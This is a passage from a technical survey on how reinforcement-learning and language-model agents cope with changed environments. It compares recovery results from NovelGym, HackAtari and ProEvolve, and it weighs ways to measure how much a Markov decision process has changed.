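and a failed run earns 0. The dissertation gives the default maximum as ten times the number of cells, or 640 steps on an 8 × 8 grid. A twenty-step solution then scores 0.972. If a shortcut reduces the best solution to ten steps, the best score rises only to 0.986, and 95% of that is 0.937. An agent still using the old route already scores above this threshold. The rule would therefore count it as having adapted before it had found the shortcut.

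Barriers have a similarly small effect on the best attainable score. If a barrier lengthens the solution from twenty steps to thirty, that score falls from 0.972 to 0.958. Because extra steps lower the score so little, a big fall in performance after a barrier mostly reflects failed runs.

### The 2022 baseline

Balloch and colleagues demonstrated the metrics in 2022 with one agent and one change. The agent, a neural network trained with PPO, learned on a 6 × 6 grid with two keys and one door. One key opened the door for the first 500,000 steps, and the other did for the next 500,000. The agent had no special means of adapting and kept learning from its rewards.

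| Metric | Result |
|---|---|
| Resilience (2022 definition) | 0.0531 |
| One-shot adaptive performance | 0.22 |
| Asymptotic adaptive performance | About 0.8 |
| Adaptive efficiency | About 300,000 steps |

The random agent always scored 0, so the resilience figure equals the old policy's score in M′. Under MiniGrid's reward formula, any successful run earns at least 0.1, so a score of 0.0531 must be an average over several runs, most of which failed. PPO learns a probability for each action, which may explain why the agent sometimes opened the door anyway.

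Balloch and colleagues call the one-shot score "reasonable" and see some promise in it. The score is hard to interpret without knowing how many test runs it covers. If the step limit was the default 360, a score of 0.22 could come from one run that succeeded after 312 steps, or it could be an average in which a little under a quarter of the runs succeeded quickly. A single slow success would be very weak evidence of how well the agent adapts after one run.

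The final average score of 0.8 is also well below the 0.97 that a twelve-step solution would earn in this room with the same step limit. It could mean that the agent always succeeded but took 80 steps, or that it used a twelve-step solution and failed in about one run in six. Later results indicate that PPO can do better. In the 2023 experiments, PPO scored 0.973 before the same kind of change and recovered to 0.971 after it, although this took about 2.25 million steps on an 8 × 8 grid.

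The agent may also have had little practice with a good policy before the change. Its first 500,000 steps covered just under 2,000 runs, an average of more than 250 steps per run. Completing a run in a room this small takes far fewer steps, so long or failed runs must have taken up most of the training.

The baseline shows that an ordinary learning agent can lose nearly all its performance when one fact about a lock changes, and can need hundreds of thousands of further steps to recover much of it. It doesn't show whether PPO adapts better or worse than other methods, because no other learning agent was tested. It also doesn't show whether knowledge of M helped, which would require a comparison with an agent that learned M′ from scratch. For a delta novelty, the agent's first period of training is a rough substitute for that comparison, since the two tasks are equally hard. Another method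 could do worse than the baseline, so the result is better read as a reference score than as a lower bound for future agents, which is what Balloch and colleagues call it.

One change also cannot test the classification. Even results for all eleven would leave doubts, because each combination has only one example. Suppose an agent copes well with DoorNumKeys and badly with TransitionDeterminism. Both are relational barriers, but the first concerns objects, the second concerns actions, and they differ in many other ways too. We would need several changes of each kind to attribute the gap to the distinction between objects and actions. Balloch and colleagues leave the distinction between changing one door and changing every door for future work, so the supplied set does not test Langley's prediction that agents recover faster from global changes than from local ones.

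## What have experiments with changed environments found?

How long an agent takes to recover from a change depends as much on the agent as on the change. The most direct evidence comes from NovelGym, where Goel and colleagues tested four agents on the same five changes. Other researchers have compared exploration methods, removed the dangers from Atari games, and replaced the tools that language models use. Some of these experiments change a process the agent has already learned, and others only give the agent an unfamiliar one.

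### Recovery times in NovelGym

In the test task, the agent crafts a pogo stick in thirteen stages, which include breaking a block of platinum, collecting rubber from a tree and trading platinum for titanium. Two of the four agents learn with PPO. They trained for 4 million steps on the original task and kept their network weights after the change. The other two are hybrids that start with a planner's description of the task and follow a plan until an action fails. They then use PPO to learn how to reach a state from which the plan can continue. One agent of each kind also gets a curiosity bonus for outcomes it predicted badly.

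Four of the changes are harmful:

- **Axe:** trees break only if the agent has selected an axe.
- **Trader:** trading works only with one empty cell between agent and trader.
- **Fence:** fences surround the trees.
- **Fire:** the crafting table is burning, and the agent must fetch a bucket of water to put it out.

An agent has recovered when it succeeds in at least 90% of runs, with a high enough average reward, over five successive periods of 4,800 steps. The table shows the average number of steps to recovery over ten random seeds.

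| Change | Hybrid | Hybrid with curiosity | PPO | PPO with curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axe | 68,160 | 71,040 | 114,240 | 169,440 |
| Trader | 96,480 | 102,720 | 350,880 | 227,040 |
| Fence | 66,400 | 69,120 | 701,760 | 854,400 |
| Fire | 252,000 | 263,520 | 127,200 | 372,960 |

In the table, plain PPO recovered from the fire in about half the time either hybrid took, although Goel and colleagues write that the hybrids adapted faster on every change. PPO's lead over the faster hybrid is about six times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A misprint is also unlikely, because Goel and colleagues cite fire as a case where curiosity made the PPO agent worse, which agrees with the table.

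The order of difficulty also differed between agents. Both hybrids recovered fastest from the fence, which took both PPO agents longest. A hybrid has to repair only the part of its plan that failed. It can break a fence beside the tree on the spot, but a burning table stops all crafting until it finds a bucket somewhere else. This may explain the hybrids' results, but it doesn't explain why plain PPO recovered so much faster from the fire than from the fence.

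The part of the MDP that changed did not predict the order either. The trader change alters only the transition function and adds nothing new to perceive or do. The axe change adds an action as well as a precondition, yet plain PPO recovered from it three times as fast as from the trader change. The size of the initial failure also did not predict recovery time. Plain PPO's success rate fell from 1 to 0 after the axe, fence and fire changes, but its recovery times ranged from 114,240 to 701,760 steps.

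The comparison between hybrids and PPO agents does not isolate the benefit of planning from differences in reward. The PPO agents' reward function changed along with the environment. During the original training, they earned rewards for intermediate goals such as trading for titanium. After the change, their only positive reward was 1,000 for a finished pogo stick, and they lost 1 at every step. The hybrids' learning problem also included a penalty of 250 for reaching a state from which no plan could continue, which gave them extra guidance.

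Agents that recovered quickly did not necessarily finish the task efficiently. Goel and colleagues define Δt as the time to finish the task before the change minus the time afterwards, so a positive value should mean that the agent became faster. But their table marks lower values as better and gives positive values for every harmful change, so the reported numbers must be the time afterwards minus the time before. On that reading, the hybrids took about 117 to 123 steps longer after the axe change than before it, while the PPO agents took only 61 to 63 steps longer. (The table gives no unit, but it is probably steps, since runs end after 400 steps.) The hybrids also slowed down more than the PPO agents after the other three harmful changes.

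### Missed shortcuts

The fifth change adds a chest containing everything needed to make a pogo stick. The hybrids ignored it because they start learning only when an action fails, and their old plan still worked. Their entries in the table are blank because the chest was not considered a novelty for them, which is a debatable reading of the theory.

The PPO agents still succeeded in nearly every run, but finished only about three steps sooner. With the chest, an agent can go to it, collect its contents, go to the table and craft in about four actions instead of thirteen stages, so the agents probably made little use of it. They had only 24,000 steps of further training, the minimum needed to meet the recovery rule.

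Balloch compared eleven exploration methods, each added to PPO, to find out what makes an agent look for such opportunities. The five changes were the new lock, lava that becomes safe, lava that becomes deadly, harmless walls replaced by lava, and a simulated walking robot whose thighs grow from 0.15 to 0.3 metres. Before each change, the agents trained until most runs had settled on a solution, which took 5 million steps for the lock and 10 million for the robot.

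Methods that add randomness or push the agent towards varied experience helped most overall. NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights, did well on the new lock. On the robot, the best results came from NoisyNets and DIAYN, a method that rewards an agent for learning many distinguishable behaviours. When the lava became safe, agents trained with some methods found the new route, while agents trained with others never did. Adding randomness helped less on this change than on others, while pushing the agent towards varied experience helped more. The methods differed very little after the barrier changes.

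A likely reason is that a barrier forces every agent to search, whereas a shortcut does not. The type of change may therefore be a better predictor of how much the exploration method matters than of total difficulty.

The experiment does not show why randomness helps. In Balloch's classification, NoisyNets and DIAYN are the only methods that use randomness and also the only ones whose exploration does not depend on how far training has progressed, so either property could explain their success. The recovery times include only runs that settled on a solution both before and after the change, so a method that usually failed but occasionally recovered fast could look efficient on this measure.

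### Agents that learn a model

An agent with a model of its environment can practise in simulation after a change instead of relying only on real experience. Balloch tested this with WorldCloner, which learns explicit rules alongside a neural policy. Each rule applies within certain ranges of values, such as the positions from which an action works. WorldCloner widens a range if the rule's effect occurs outside it. If an outcome contradicts a rule, WorldCloner splits the rule and adds another to cover the new case. It then uses the corrected rules to simulate the changed environment and retrain the policy.

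The other agents were plain PPO and DreamerV2, which learns a neural network model and trains inside it. DreamerV2 recovered from the new lock first, then WorldCloner, then PPO. When lava became safe, WorldCloner found the shortcut before PPO, and DreamerV2 never found it. When lava became harmful, WorldCloner and DreamerV2 recovered at the same time, while PPO was slower and never regained the maximum score.

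A learned model evidently helps with some changes but can also keep an agent from trying something it has learned to avoid. DreamerV2 had to step onto the lava to discover that it was safe, and a model that still predicted harm would have discouraged that step. These results average only three runs per agent, so small differences in ranking may be due to chance.

Balloch also built concept bottleneck world models, in which part of the network must predict facts that people have named, such as whether a mug is in the microwave. On LIBERO-90, a dataset of robot manipulation tasks, the model identified these facts with 91.9% average accuracy. That figure doesn't measure recovery from a change, but Balloch also concludes that including the concepts helped the agent preserve knowledge and adapt.

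### Easier Atari games

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on modified Atari games, most of which were easier than the originals. Their tool, HackAtari, edits a game's memory while the game runs. It offers more than 200 variations, such as stopping traffic, recolouring a character or removing enemies. Most agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original game.

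The agents had learned the original games and then played the changed ones without further learning. The experiment therefore measures how well their old policies work after the change, not how fast they adapt. The table shows typical scores before and after a change for two of the agents and for people. IMPALA is a learning method that gathers experience from many copies of the game at once.

| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
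|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Freeway | All cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite | Ice blocks aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball turned red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Pong | Opponent freezes after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

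The Pong result occurs because an agent can learn to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball in the original game. This fails when the paddle stops moving. In Kangaroo, the monkeys are dangerous, but the player earns points by punching them. Removing them makes the game safer but also removes rewards that the old policy had learned to collect. People did better by climbing to the baby kangaroo, which is the goal of the game.

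IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games in the human comparison, and the other pixel-based agents did worse. But when the flying enemies in StarGunner stood still, IMPALA's score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000.

For the human comparison, Delfosse and colleagues recruited players online and assigned each one a game. The paper gives different numbers of participants in different places (128, 134 and 160). Players practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original game for 15 minutes and then played one variation for another 15. Scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. The exceptions were Ms. Pac-Man and Bank Heist. The Bank Heist variation adds police cars that chase the player.

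This is good evidence that most of the variations are no harder for people, but it may overstate how much better people adapt than the agents. The players always played the variation last, after up to half an hour of practice, and they could learn from their mistakes while playing it, which the agents could not. The players were also beginners with plenty of room to improve. In Breakout they scored 8 on the original game, compared with 391 for PPO. A closer comparison would let the agents keep training on the variation and measure how much play they needed to adapt.

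The difficulty of a colour change depends on what the agent perceives. Delfosse and colleagues also tested PPO agents that receive the positions of objects instead of raw pixels. With an input that marks objects but omits their colours, the Breakout score fell only from 259 to 256 when the paddle and ball turned red. Recolouring changes an agent's observation function only if the agent receives colour. The same kind of input gave no protection when the game itself changed in Frostbite, where the score fell from 290 to 4.

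SCoBots, agents that base their decisions on object properties and the relations between them, lost less than 30% of their score on 9 of the 15 games. But they often started with much lower scores, such as 21 in Breakout, so their relative stability would not make them the better choice for someone who cares about the final score.

### Changes during a run

In NovelGym and HackAtari, each run uses one version of the rules. *AbideGym* (Aryan, Liu and Childress, 2025) describes a version of the MiniGrid key-and-door task in which the rules can change during a run. If the agent stays in one place for too long, its key stops working and an orange tile appears that unlocks the door instead. If the agent still does not move, the grid expands, for example from 4 × 4 to 6 × 6 cells, and the agent returns to the start.

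The sudden change surprises an agent only once, because the rule that idleness disables the key is fixed and AbideGym exposes the counter that triggers it. An agent that trains there from the beginning can learn the whole arrangement as one stationary process. It might even learn to wait on purpose when the tile would offer a quicker route than the key. An agent that never stands still will not encounter the change.

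Aryan and colleagues suggest a better test of novelty, in which an agent first masters the ordinary task and then moves to AbideGym, where the environment changes in the middle of a run. They present the design and an idealised timeline of how an agent might progress, but no results from actual agents.

### Tools that appear and disappear

Language-model agents often act by calling software tools, for instance to look up an order or cancel a flight. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, built ProEvolve, a system that changes the tools together with the structure of the data they use. It represents an environment as a graph whose nodes are types of data, such as a user's ID or an order's contents, and whose links include the tools that lead from one type to another.

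ProEvolve edits the graph in three stages. It first adds a capability, such as paying in instalments. Next it adds shortcuts, such as a tool that goes directly from a user to their past purchases. Finally it removes some tools or data. Li and colleagues ran this sequence 50 times, each time starting from the same online shop, which produced 200 environments (counting the original once per sequence) and 3,000 tasks.

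The table shows the average share of each task's stages that five models completed. In the last two columns, the model also received a record of its experience with earlier versions, either as raw transcripts or as summaries.

| Model | Original | After additions | After shortcuts | After removals | Removals, with transcripts | Removals, with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
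| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Every model did worse after the removals than after the shortcuts. GPT-5 averaged 20.6 tool calls per task after the removals, compared with 8.1 in the original shop, because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked. GPT-5 scored highest with the shortcuts, but Qwen3-235B did worse with them than in the original shop.

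Li and colleagues go too far in treating the score differences between versions as measurements of specific abilities, such as robustness to lost tools. The system generates new tasks for each version, so the scores before and after an edit come from different tasks. Scores on the final version also reflect all three edits, not just the removals.

In the first four columns, the models have no record of earlier versions of the shop, so each version is an unfamiliar environment to them, even though it was developed from the one before. Only the memory tests measure what happens when a process changes after the agent has experienced it. After the removals, transcripts lowered the scores of four of the five models. Summaries helped GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 but hurt the other three, most of all Qwen3-235B.

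Outdated experience is a plausible cause, since the most common failure was calling a wrong or obsolete tool. But the scores are noisy. Transcripts raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 0.53 to 0.68 in the unchanged shop, so a difference of 0.1 after the removals is weak evidence about the effect of the change itself. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may recover better.

### Unfamiliar environments with fixed rules

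In *LatentGym*, Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) gave language models a sequence of ten tasks that share a hidden pattern. In one example, the model must guess a number between 1 and 1,000, but the answer is always 592, 781 or 926. A model that learns this can finish later tasks in a few guesses. The pattern never changes within a sequence, so the model faces an unfamiliar process rather than a changed one. In the language of non-stationary MDPs, the model has to identify a hidden mode that never switches.

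Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash often started each task with the same binary search, as if they had no earlier experience. In another version, Gemini remarked that the previous nine answers had all been between 1,461 and 2,278, but still made 5,365 its first guess. After a real change, an agent could similarly detect that the rules are different but continue with its old strategy.

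Mittal and colleagues reduced the problem by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for the whole sequence of tasks instead of for each task alone. Its total reward over ten guessing tasks was 5.78, compared with 3.36 after training on single tasks and 2.23 without either kind of training. To find the source of the gain, they had one model play the first tasks and another continue from the same history. In number guessing, most of the improvement came from using evidence better rather than gathering better evidence.

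In *AutoEnv*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) used AI to generate 36 unfamiliar text environments with different rules, rewards and observations. The seven language models they tested earned between 12% and 49% of the estimated maximum reward. They also tried four ways of improving an agent by using its own runs to revise either its instructions or its code. Across all 36 environments, the best single method raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 39.4% to 42.4%. Choosing the best method for each environment would have raised it to 47.8%, although this figure benefits from picking the methods after seeing the results.

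Eight of the environments have misleading descriptions. For example, poison might restore health and water reduce it. When Zhang and colleagues reversed only the descriptions in ordinary environments, leaving the rules alone, the models' performance fell by 68.8%. The models nevertheless did better on the original eight than on the ordinary environments, scoring 40.7% on average compared with 34.9%, probably because those eight were simpler in other ways.

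The same problem affects any ranking of MDP changes, such as NovGrid's, that is based on one or two examples of each type. The reversed descriptions also show that an environment can contradict what an agent has learned even on the agent's first visit. The models had learned what poison usually does before they ever played these games.

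## How can the size of a change be measured?

NovGrid can classify a change as a barrier or a shortcut, but not as large or small. Balloch and colleagues describe measuring size as important future work because it would let researchers compare changes and know how much adaptation to expect. In a dissertation two years later, Balloch still calls for a more precise way to measure how much an environment has changed.

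There are many ways to measure how much two Markov decision processes differ. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Visús, García and Fernández, 2021) divides them into model-based measures, which compare parts of the processes such as their transitions or rewards, and performance-based measures, which compare how agents perform in them.

### Four changes to one room

Suppose an agent has learned the best policy for the key-and-door room, which has a value of 0.590 from the start state, and one of four changes then occurs. Regret is the best value achievable in the changed MDP, M′, minus the old policy's value in M′.

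| Change | Actions in the best solution | Best value in M′ | Old policy in M′ | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New lock: the blue key opens the door instead of the yellow one | 6 | 0.590 | 0 | 0.590 |
| Two locks: the door needs both keys, one after the other | 9 | 0.430 | 0 | 0.430 |
| Unlocked door: the door needs no key | 4 | 0.729 | 0.590 | 0.139 |
| Side room: an empty cupboard in a room the agent never visits no longer opens | 6 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0 |

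(Each lock takes its own action, so the second version is one action longer than the earlier one, where a single action used both keys.)

Regret differs from the drop in the old policy's value. The unlocked door causes no drop, but the agent has a regret of 0.139 because it misses the shorter route. The door that starts to jam causes a small drop but no regret. Regret also doesn't measure how hard the new task is. The two locks make the task longer than the new lock does, but they cause less regret because the agent has less reward left to miss.

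### Distances between transition functions

The total variation distance compares the outcomes of one action in one state:

TV = ½ Σₓ |P(x | s, a) − P′(x | s, a)|

where x is the next state. It equals the share of probability that has moved, from 0 for identical outcomes to 1 for outcomes with nothing in common. The usual way to get a single number for the whole process is to take the largest value over all states and actions.

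All four changes then score 1, because each completely changes the result of at least one action. This measure can therefore give the same score to a change that ruins the policy and one that the agent will never encounter. The variation budget for transitions has the same problem, because it also takes a maximum.

Averaging over all states and actions would distinguish some changes, but the result would depend on the size of the model. Adding a thousand empty rooms would lower the new lock's score. Weighting each state and action by how often the old policy uses it would correctly give the side room a score of 0, but it would also give the unlocked door a score of 0, because the agent never tries that door without a key.

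Total variation also ignores how different the outcomes are. If a slippery floor makes a robot miss its target cell on one step in ten, the total variation distance is 0.1 whether the robot lands one cell away or ten. The Wasserstein distance, which the theory of bounded drift uses to limit the speed of change, is 0.1 in the first case and 1 in the second. But somebody has to define the distance between states. If that definition counted only the agent's position, the new lock would have a Wasserstein distance of 0, because the agent is standing at the door whether or not the door opens.

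Balloch and colleagues also suggest the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how improbable the outcomes of one distribution are under another. It is infinite whenever M′ produces an outcome that was impossible in M, and all four changes produce such outcomes. *Deep Transfer Q-Learning for Offline Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the difference between tasks by the gap in their rewards and the ratio of their transition probabilities. For the new lock, the ratio of new to old probability is 0 for one outcome of "open the door" and undefined for the other. Both measures are better suited to changes in how likely outcomes are, such as when a floor becomes more slippery, than to changes in which outcomes are possible.

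### The simulation lemma

A distance between transition functions is more useful if it bounds how much reward an agent could lose. The simulation lemma gives such a bound. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 in work on exploration, and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) restates its proof and improves the bound.

Let V and V′ be the values of the same policy in M and M′. Let ε be the largest difference in expected reward for any state and action, and δ the largest total variation distance. Suppose that values always lie between 0 and V_max. Writing R and P for the rewards and transitions under the policy, the Bellman equation gives

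V(s) − V′(s) = R(s) − R′(s) + γ[Σₓ P(x | s)V(x) − Σₓ P′(x | s)V′(x)]

Adding and subtracting Σₓ P′(x | s)V(x) inside the brackets splits the difference into three parts:

V(s) − V′(s) = [R(s) − R′(s)] + γ Σₓ [P(x | s) − P′(x | s)]V(x) + γ Σₓ P′(x | s)[V(x) − V′(x)]

The reward part is at most ε. The transition part is at most γδV_max, because at most a share δ of the probability moves, and moving it changes the value by at most V_max. The last part is an average of the differences at the next states, so it is at most γΔ, where Δ is the largest difference in value at any state. Therefore Δ ≤ ε + γδV_max + γΔ, and rearranging gives

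Δ ≤ (ε + γδV_max) / (1 − γ)

In the key-and-door room, ε = 0, δ = 1 and V_max = 1, so the bound is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 for all four changes. Values there never exceed 1, so the bound gives no information. The standard version is even looser because it allows a reward of 1 at every step, which makes V_max 10 and the bound 90.

The bound is loose because the derivation charges for the same divergence repeatedly. Once the runs in M and M′ have nothing in common, they can't diverge further, but the recursion adds another δ at every step. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions over states still overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ, and for rewards between 0 and 1 this leads to

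Δ ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε) / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

They prove that no bound using only ε and δ can be tighter. With ε = 0, the worst case is an agent that earns 1 at every step in M but in M′ has a probability δ at each step of moving permanently to a state with no reward. For γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the bound falls from 9 to 4.7. For δ = 1, the bound is 9 and values can reach 10, so it is of little use when the change is a new lock.

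The lemma's bound can be far larger than the actual effect, even for a small change. When the door starts to jam on one attempt in ten, δ is 0.1 and the bound with V_max = 1 is 0.9. The largest actual drop in value is about 0.009, for an agent already at the door with the key.

The bound can be tighter if it considers only what a particular policy does. *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) proves a version of the lemma in which the two processes need to be similar only for the policy under evaluation. From the start of the room, the old policy never tries the door without a key and never enters the side room, so a bound limited to its route is 0 for those two changes. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) includes a version based on the distance between the distributions of whole runs. If that distance is total variation and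 returns are between 0 and 1, the drop is at most 1 for the new lock and the two locks, and 0 for the other changes. The actual drops are 0.590 in the first two cases and 0 in the others.

Lobel and Parr show that regret is at most twice the simulation bound, because the bound must account for the difference between M and M′ under both the old policy and the new best policy. In this example, the doubled bound is 18. Bounding regret requires comparing M and M′ beyond the old policy's route, since the new best policy may go elsewhere. If the two are similar along that route, the old policy is guaranteed to still work, but a better one may have appeared.

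### Bisimulation metrics

Under bisimulation, two states are equivalent if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to equivalent states with the same probabilities. A difference of 0.001 in one probability is enough to break the equivalence, so *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) replaces it with a distance between states.

Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define the distance between a state s of M and a state s′ of M′ as

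d(s, s′) = maxₐ { |R(s, a) − R′(s′, a)| + γW_d(P(· | s, a), P′(· | s′, a)) }

W_d is the Wasserstein distance with d itself as the distance between states. The distance between an open door and a closed one therefore depends on the rewards that follow and doesn't have to be chosen separately. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that using any other distance in the formula would define a different measure. Although d appears in its own definition, repeatedly applying the right-hand side, starting from d = 0 for every pair of states, converges to d when γ is below 1. Tao and colleagues prove that the optimal values of s and s′ differ by at most d(s, s′).

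When nothing is random, d can be calculated by sending the same actions to one agent in M and another in M′, and choosing the actions that make the discounted differences in reward as large as possible. For the new lock, the best choice is to fetch the yellow key and head for the goal. The agent in M arrives on the sixth action, which contributes 0.590, while the agent in M′ is stuck at the door. The next six actions take the agent in M′ to the blue key, back to the door and on to the goal. Its reward on the twelfth action contributes another 0.9¹¹, or 0.314, for a total of 0.904.

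The table gives distances between the start states. The fixed-policy version is explained below.

| Change | Largest total variation | Bisimulation | Bisimulation for the old policy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New lock | 1 | 0.904 | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| Two locks | 1 | 0.904 | 0.590 | 0.430 |
| Unlocked door | 1 | 1.116 | 0 | 0.139 |
| Side room | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bisimulation correctly ignores the cupboard, which has no effect on reward. But even though the old policy works as well as before, bisimulation makes the unlocked door the largest change, because some sequence of actions earns a large reward early in M′ but not in M.

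Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, note that taking the maximum over all actions is too pessimistic when only one policy is of interest. If the side room gained a pit with no way out, the old policy would still have no regret. But the bisimulation distance would be at least 0.478, because an agent could enter the side room, leave it and reach the goal in eight actions in M but not in M′.

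*Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) introduced a version tied to one policy, which compares the rewards and next states that result from that policy's actions. According to *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), this kind of distance can compare the behaviour produced by two policies or by two MDPs. In the room example, it equals the drop in the old policy's value, so it also does not detect the unlocked door.

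A further variant, the lax bisimulation metric, allows an action in one process to correspond to a different action in the other. Zurek and colleagues describe it as a game in which a challenger picks an action in either process to expose a difference, and a matcher replies with the most similar action in the other. After the new lock, the matcher can answer any action involving the yellow key with the same action involving the blue key, and vice versa, so the distance is 0. This is correct as a measure of whether M′ is as good a place to be as M, but it would be a badly misleading prediction of how the old policy will do.

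These metrics are also hard to compute. Castro says the original ones take a lot of computation and require a table of every state, and offers approximations for large deterministic problems. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) gives a faster exact method by treating the calculation as planning against an adversary that chooses the transition probabilities.

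Estimating the distances from experience takes a great deal of data. Tao and colleagues give a formula for the number of samples that guarantees a chosen accuracy. With 20 states, rewards between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9, the formula gives about 600 million samples of each action in each state for an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence.

Their bound on regret is loose too. For a policy that was optimal in M, regret in M′ is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest distance between corresponding states. For the new lock, this bound is more than 18. In tests on random processes with 20 states and 5 actions, the bound always held, whereas an earlier distance between MDPs was sometimes below the actual regret. The bound is therefore more trustworthy than the earlier measure, but not precise enough to predict how badly an agent will do after one abrupt change.

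### Edit distance

Another approach is to count the edits that turn one description into the other. With the generator of planning domains, a new lock may need one edit or two, depending on how the file represents keys.

Alspector (2021), in *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty*, applies the idea to the agent's own model instead of a description of the world. Alspector hypothesizes that adaptation is harder when the agent has to rewrite more of what it knows. The ideal measure would be the length of the shortest program that turns the old solution into an adequate new one, divided by the length of the shortest program for the new solution. A score near 0 would mean that almost nothing needed rewriting, and a score near 1 would mean that the old solution was no help.

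No general method can compute these shortest lengths, so Alspector substitutes compressed ones. Let C_old be the compressed length of the best model the agent could have formed in training, and C_new the length of a near-optimal model after the change. Alspector suggests that the distance may be

(C_new − C_old) / C_new

This version works poorly for the key-and-door room. Replacing "yellow" with "blue" in the rule for opening the door barely changes the model's length, so the new lock scores about 0. Removing the need for a key shortens the model, which makes the score negative. Counting the edited facts would avoid both results, as would the normalised compression distance, which Alspector also describes. This distance is based on how much longer the two models are when compressed together than the shorter one is when compressed alone.

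Neither remedy connects the size of an edit to its consequences. The new lock and the stuck cupboard each change one fact, but the regret is 0.590 for the lock and 0 for the cupboard. Dividing by the length of the model also makes the same edit look smaller for an agent that knows more. Alspector leaves experimental tests to future work, so it is still unknown whether the distance predicts difficulty.

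### Measuring performance

The drop and the regret measure consequences directly. An experimenter can estimate the drop, which Balloch's dissertation calls resilience, by running the old policy in M′. Estimating regret also requires finding the best value achievable in M′, which generally means solving the new task. The experimenter can use the final score of a well-trained agent instead, but if that agent has missed a shortcut, the estimate of regret will be too low.

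Neither number shows how long recovery will take. In NovelGym, plain PPO recovered from some complete failures several times faster than from others.

Visús and colleagues describe a measure that takes learning into account. The reuse gain compares an agent that learns M′ starting with knowledge of M to one that learns M′ from nothing, in terms of initial performance, time to convergence or final performance. They consider it the best measure of similarity when it is calculated after learning has finished, but by then it is too late to help decide what knowledge to reuse. The gain also depends on how the agent reuses its knowledge, and they conclude that there is probably no single best measure for all methods and problems.

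Compliance, another measure in their taxonomy, needs only samples. It is the average probability, under M, of the transitions observed in M′. Suppose the agent follows its old policy after the lock is added, and the run stops after ten steps. The first three transitions have probability 1 in M and the seven failed attempts to open the door have probability 0, so compliance is 0.3. If the run lasted 100 steps, compliance would be 0.03 for the same change. After the door is unlocked, compliance along the old route stays at 1.

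### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on the purpose and on how much one knows about M′.

| Purpose | Measure | What it requires from M′ |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee that no policy's value changes much | Total variation with the simulation lemma | Rewards and transition probabilities for every state and action |
| Find states with similar prospects in M and M′ | Bisimulation metric | The same, and far more computation |
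| Estimate how much knowledge an agent must rewrite | Representation edit distance | A near-optimal model or solution |
| Measure immediate harm | Drop in the old policy's value | Runs with the old policy |
| Include missed improvements | Regret | Runs with the old policy, and the best available value |
| Find out whether earlier learning helped | Reuse gain | Full training runs with and without that learning |

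Regret is the most informative of these measures for comparing changes in an experiment, because it reflects the unlocked door but not the cupboard. However, it is calculated for a particular policy, so it can't describe a change independently of any agent. Doctor and colleagues similarly argue that a measure of a domain's complexity would be skewed if it were based only on the environment or only on the agent. A researcher could reasonably report regret alongside recovery time and a description of what changed.

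An agent inside the changed room has much less information. It could estimate the drop from its failed runs after the new lock, but it would have to try the door to discover its regret after the door was unlocked.

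## How does the theory of novelty that grew out of classification define it?

A classifier assigns each input to a class, for example by naming the animal in a photograph. Classification researchers first treated novelty as a property of single inputs, not as a change in the rules of an environment. Some of them later helped build a theory meant for every kind of agent. That theory defines a state of the world as novel if it differs enough from every state experienced before.

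### Open-set recognition

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) pointed out that almost all tests of image recognition were "closed set", meaning every class in the test had also appeared in training. It formalised a more realistic task, open-set recognition, in which inputs from unknown classes can appear during testing. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) says the classifier must be accurate on the classes it was trained on and also deal effectively with those it was not. It usually does this by labelling inputs from the unknown classes "unknown". Holder and colleagues give the example of a new disease in medical images, which a closed-set system would diagnose as one of the diseases it was trained on.

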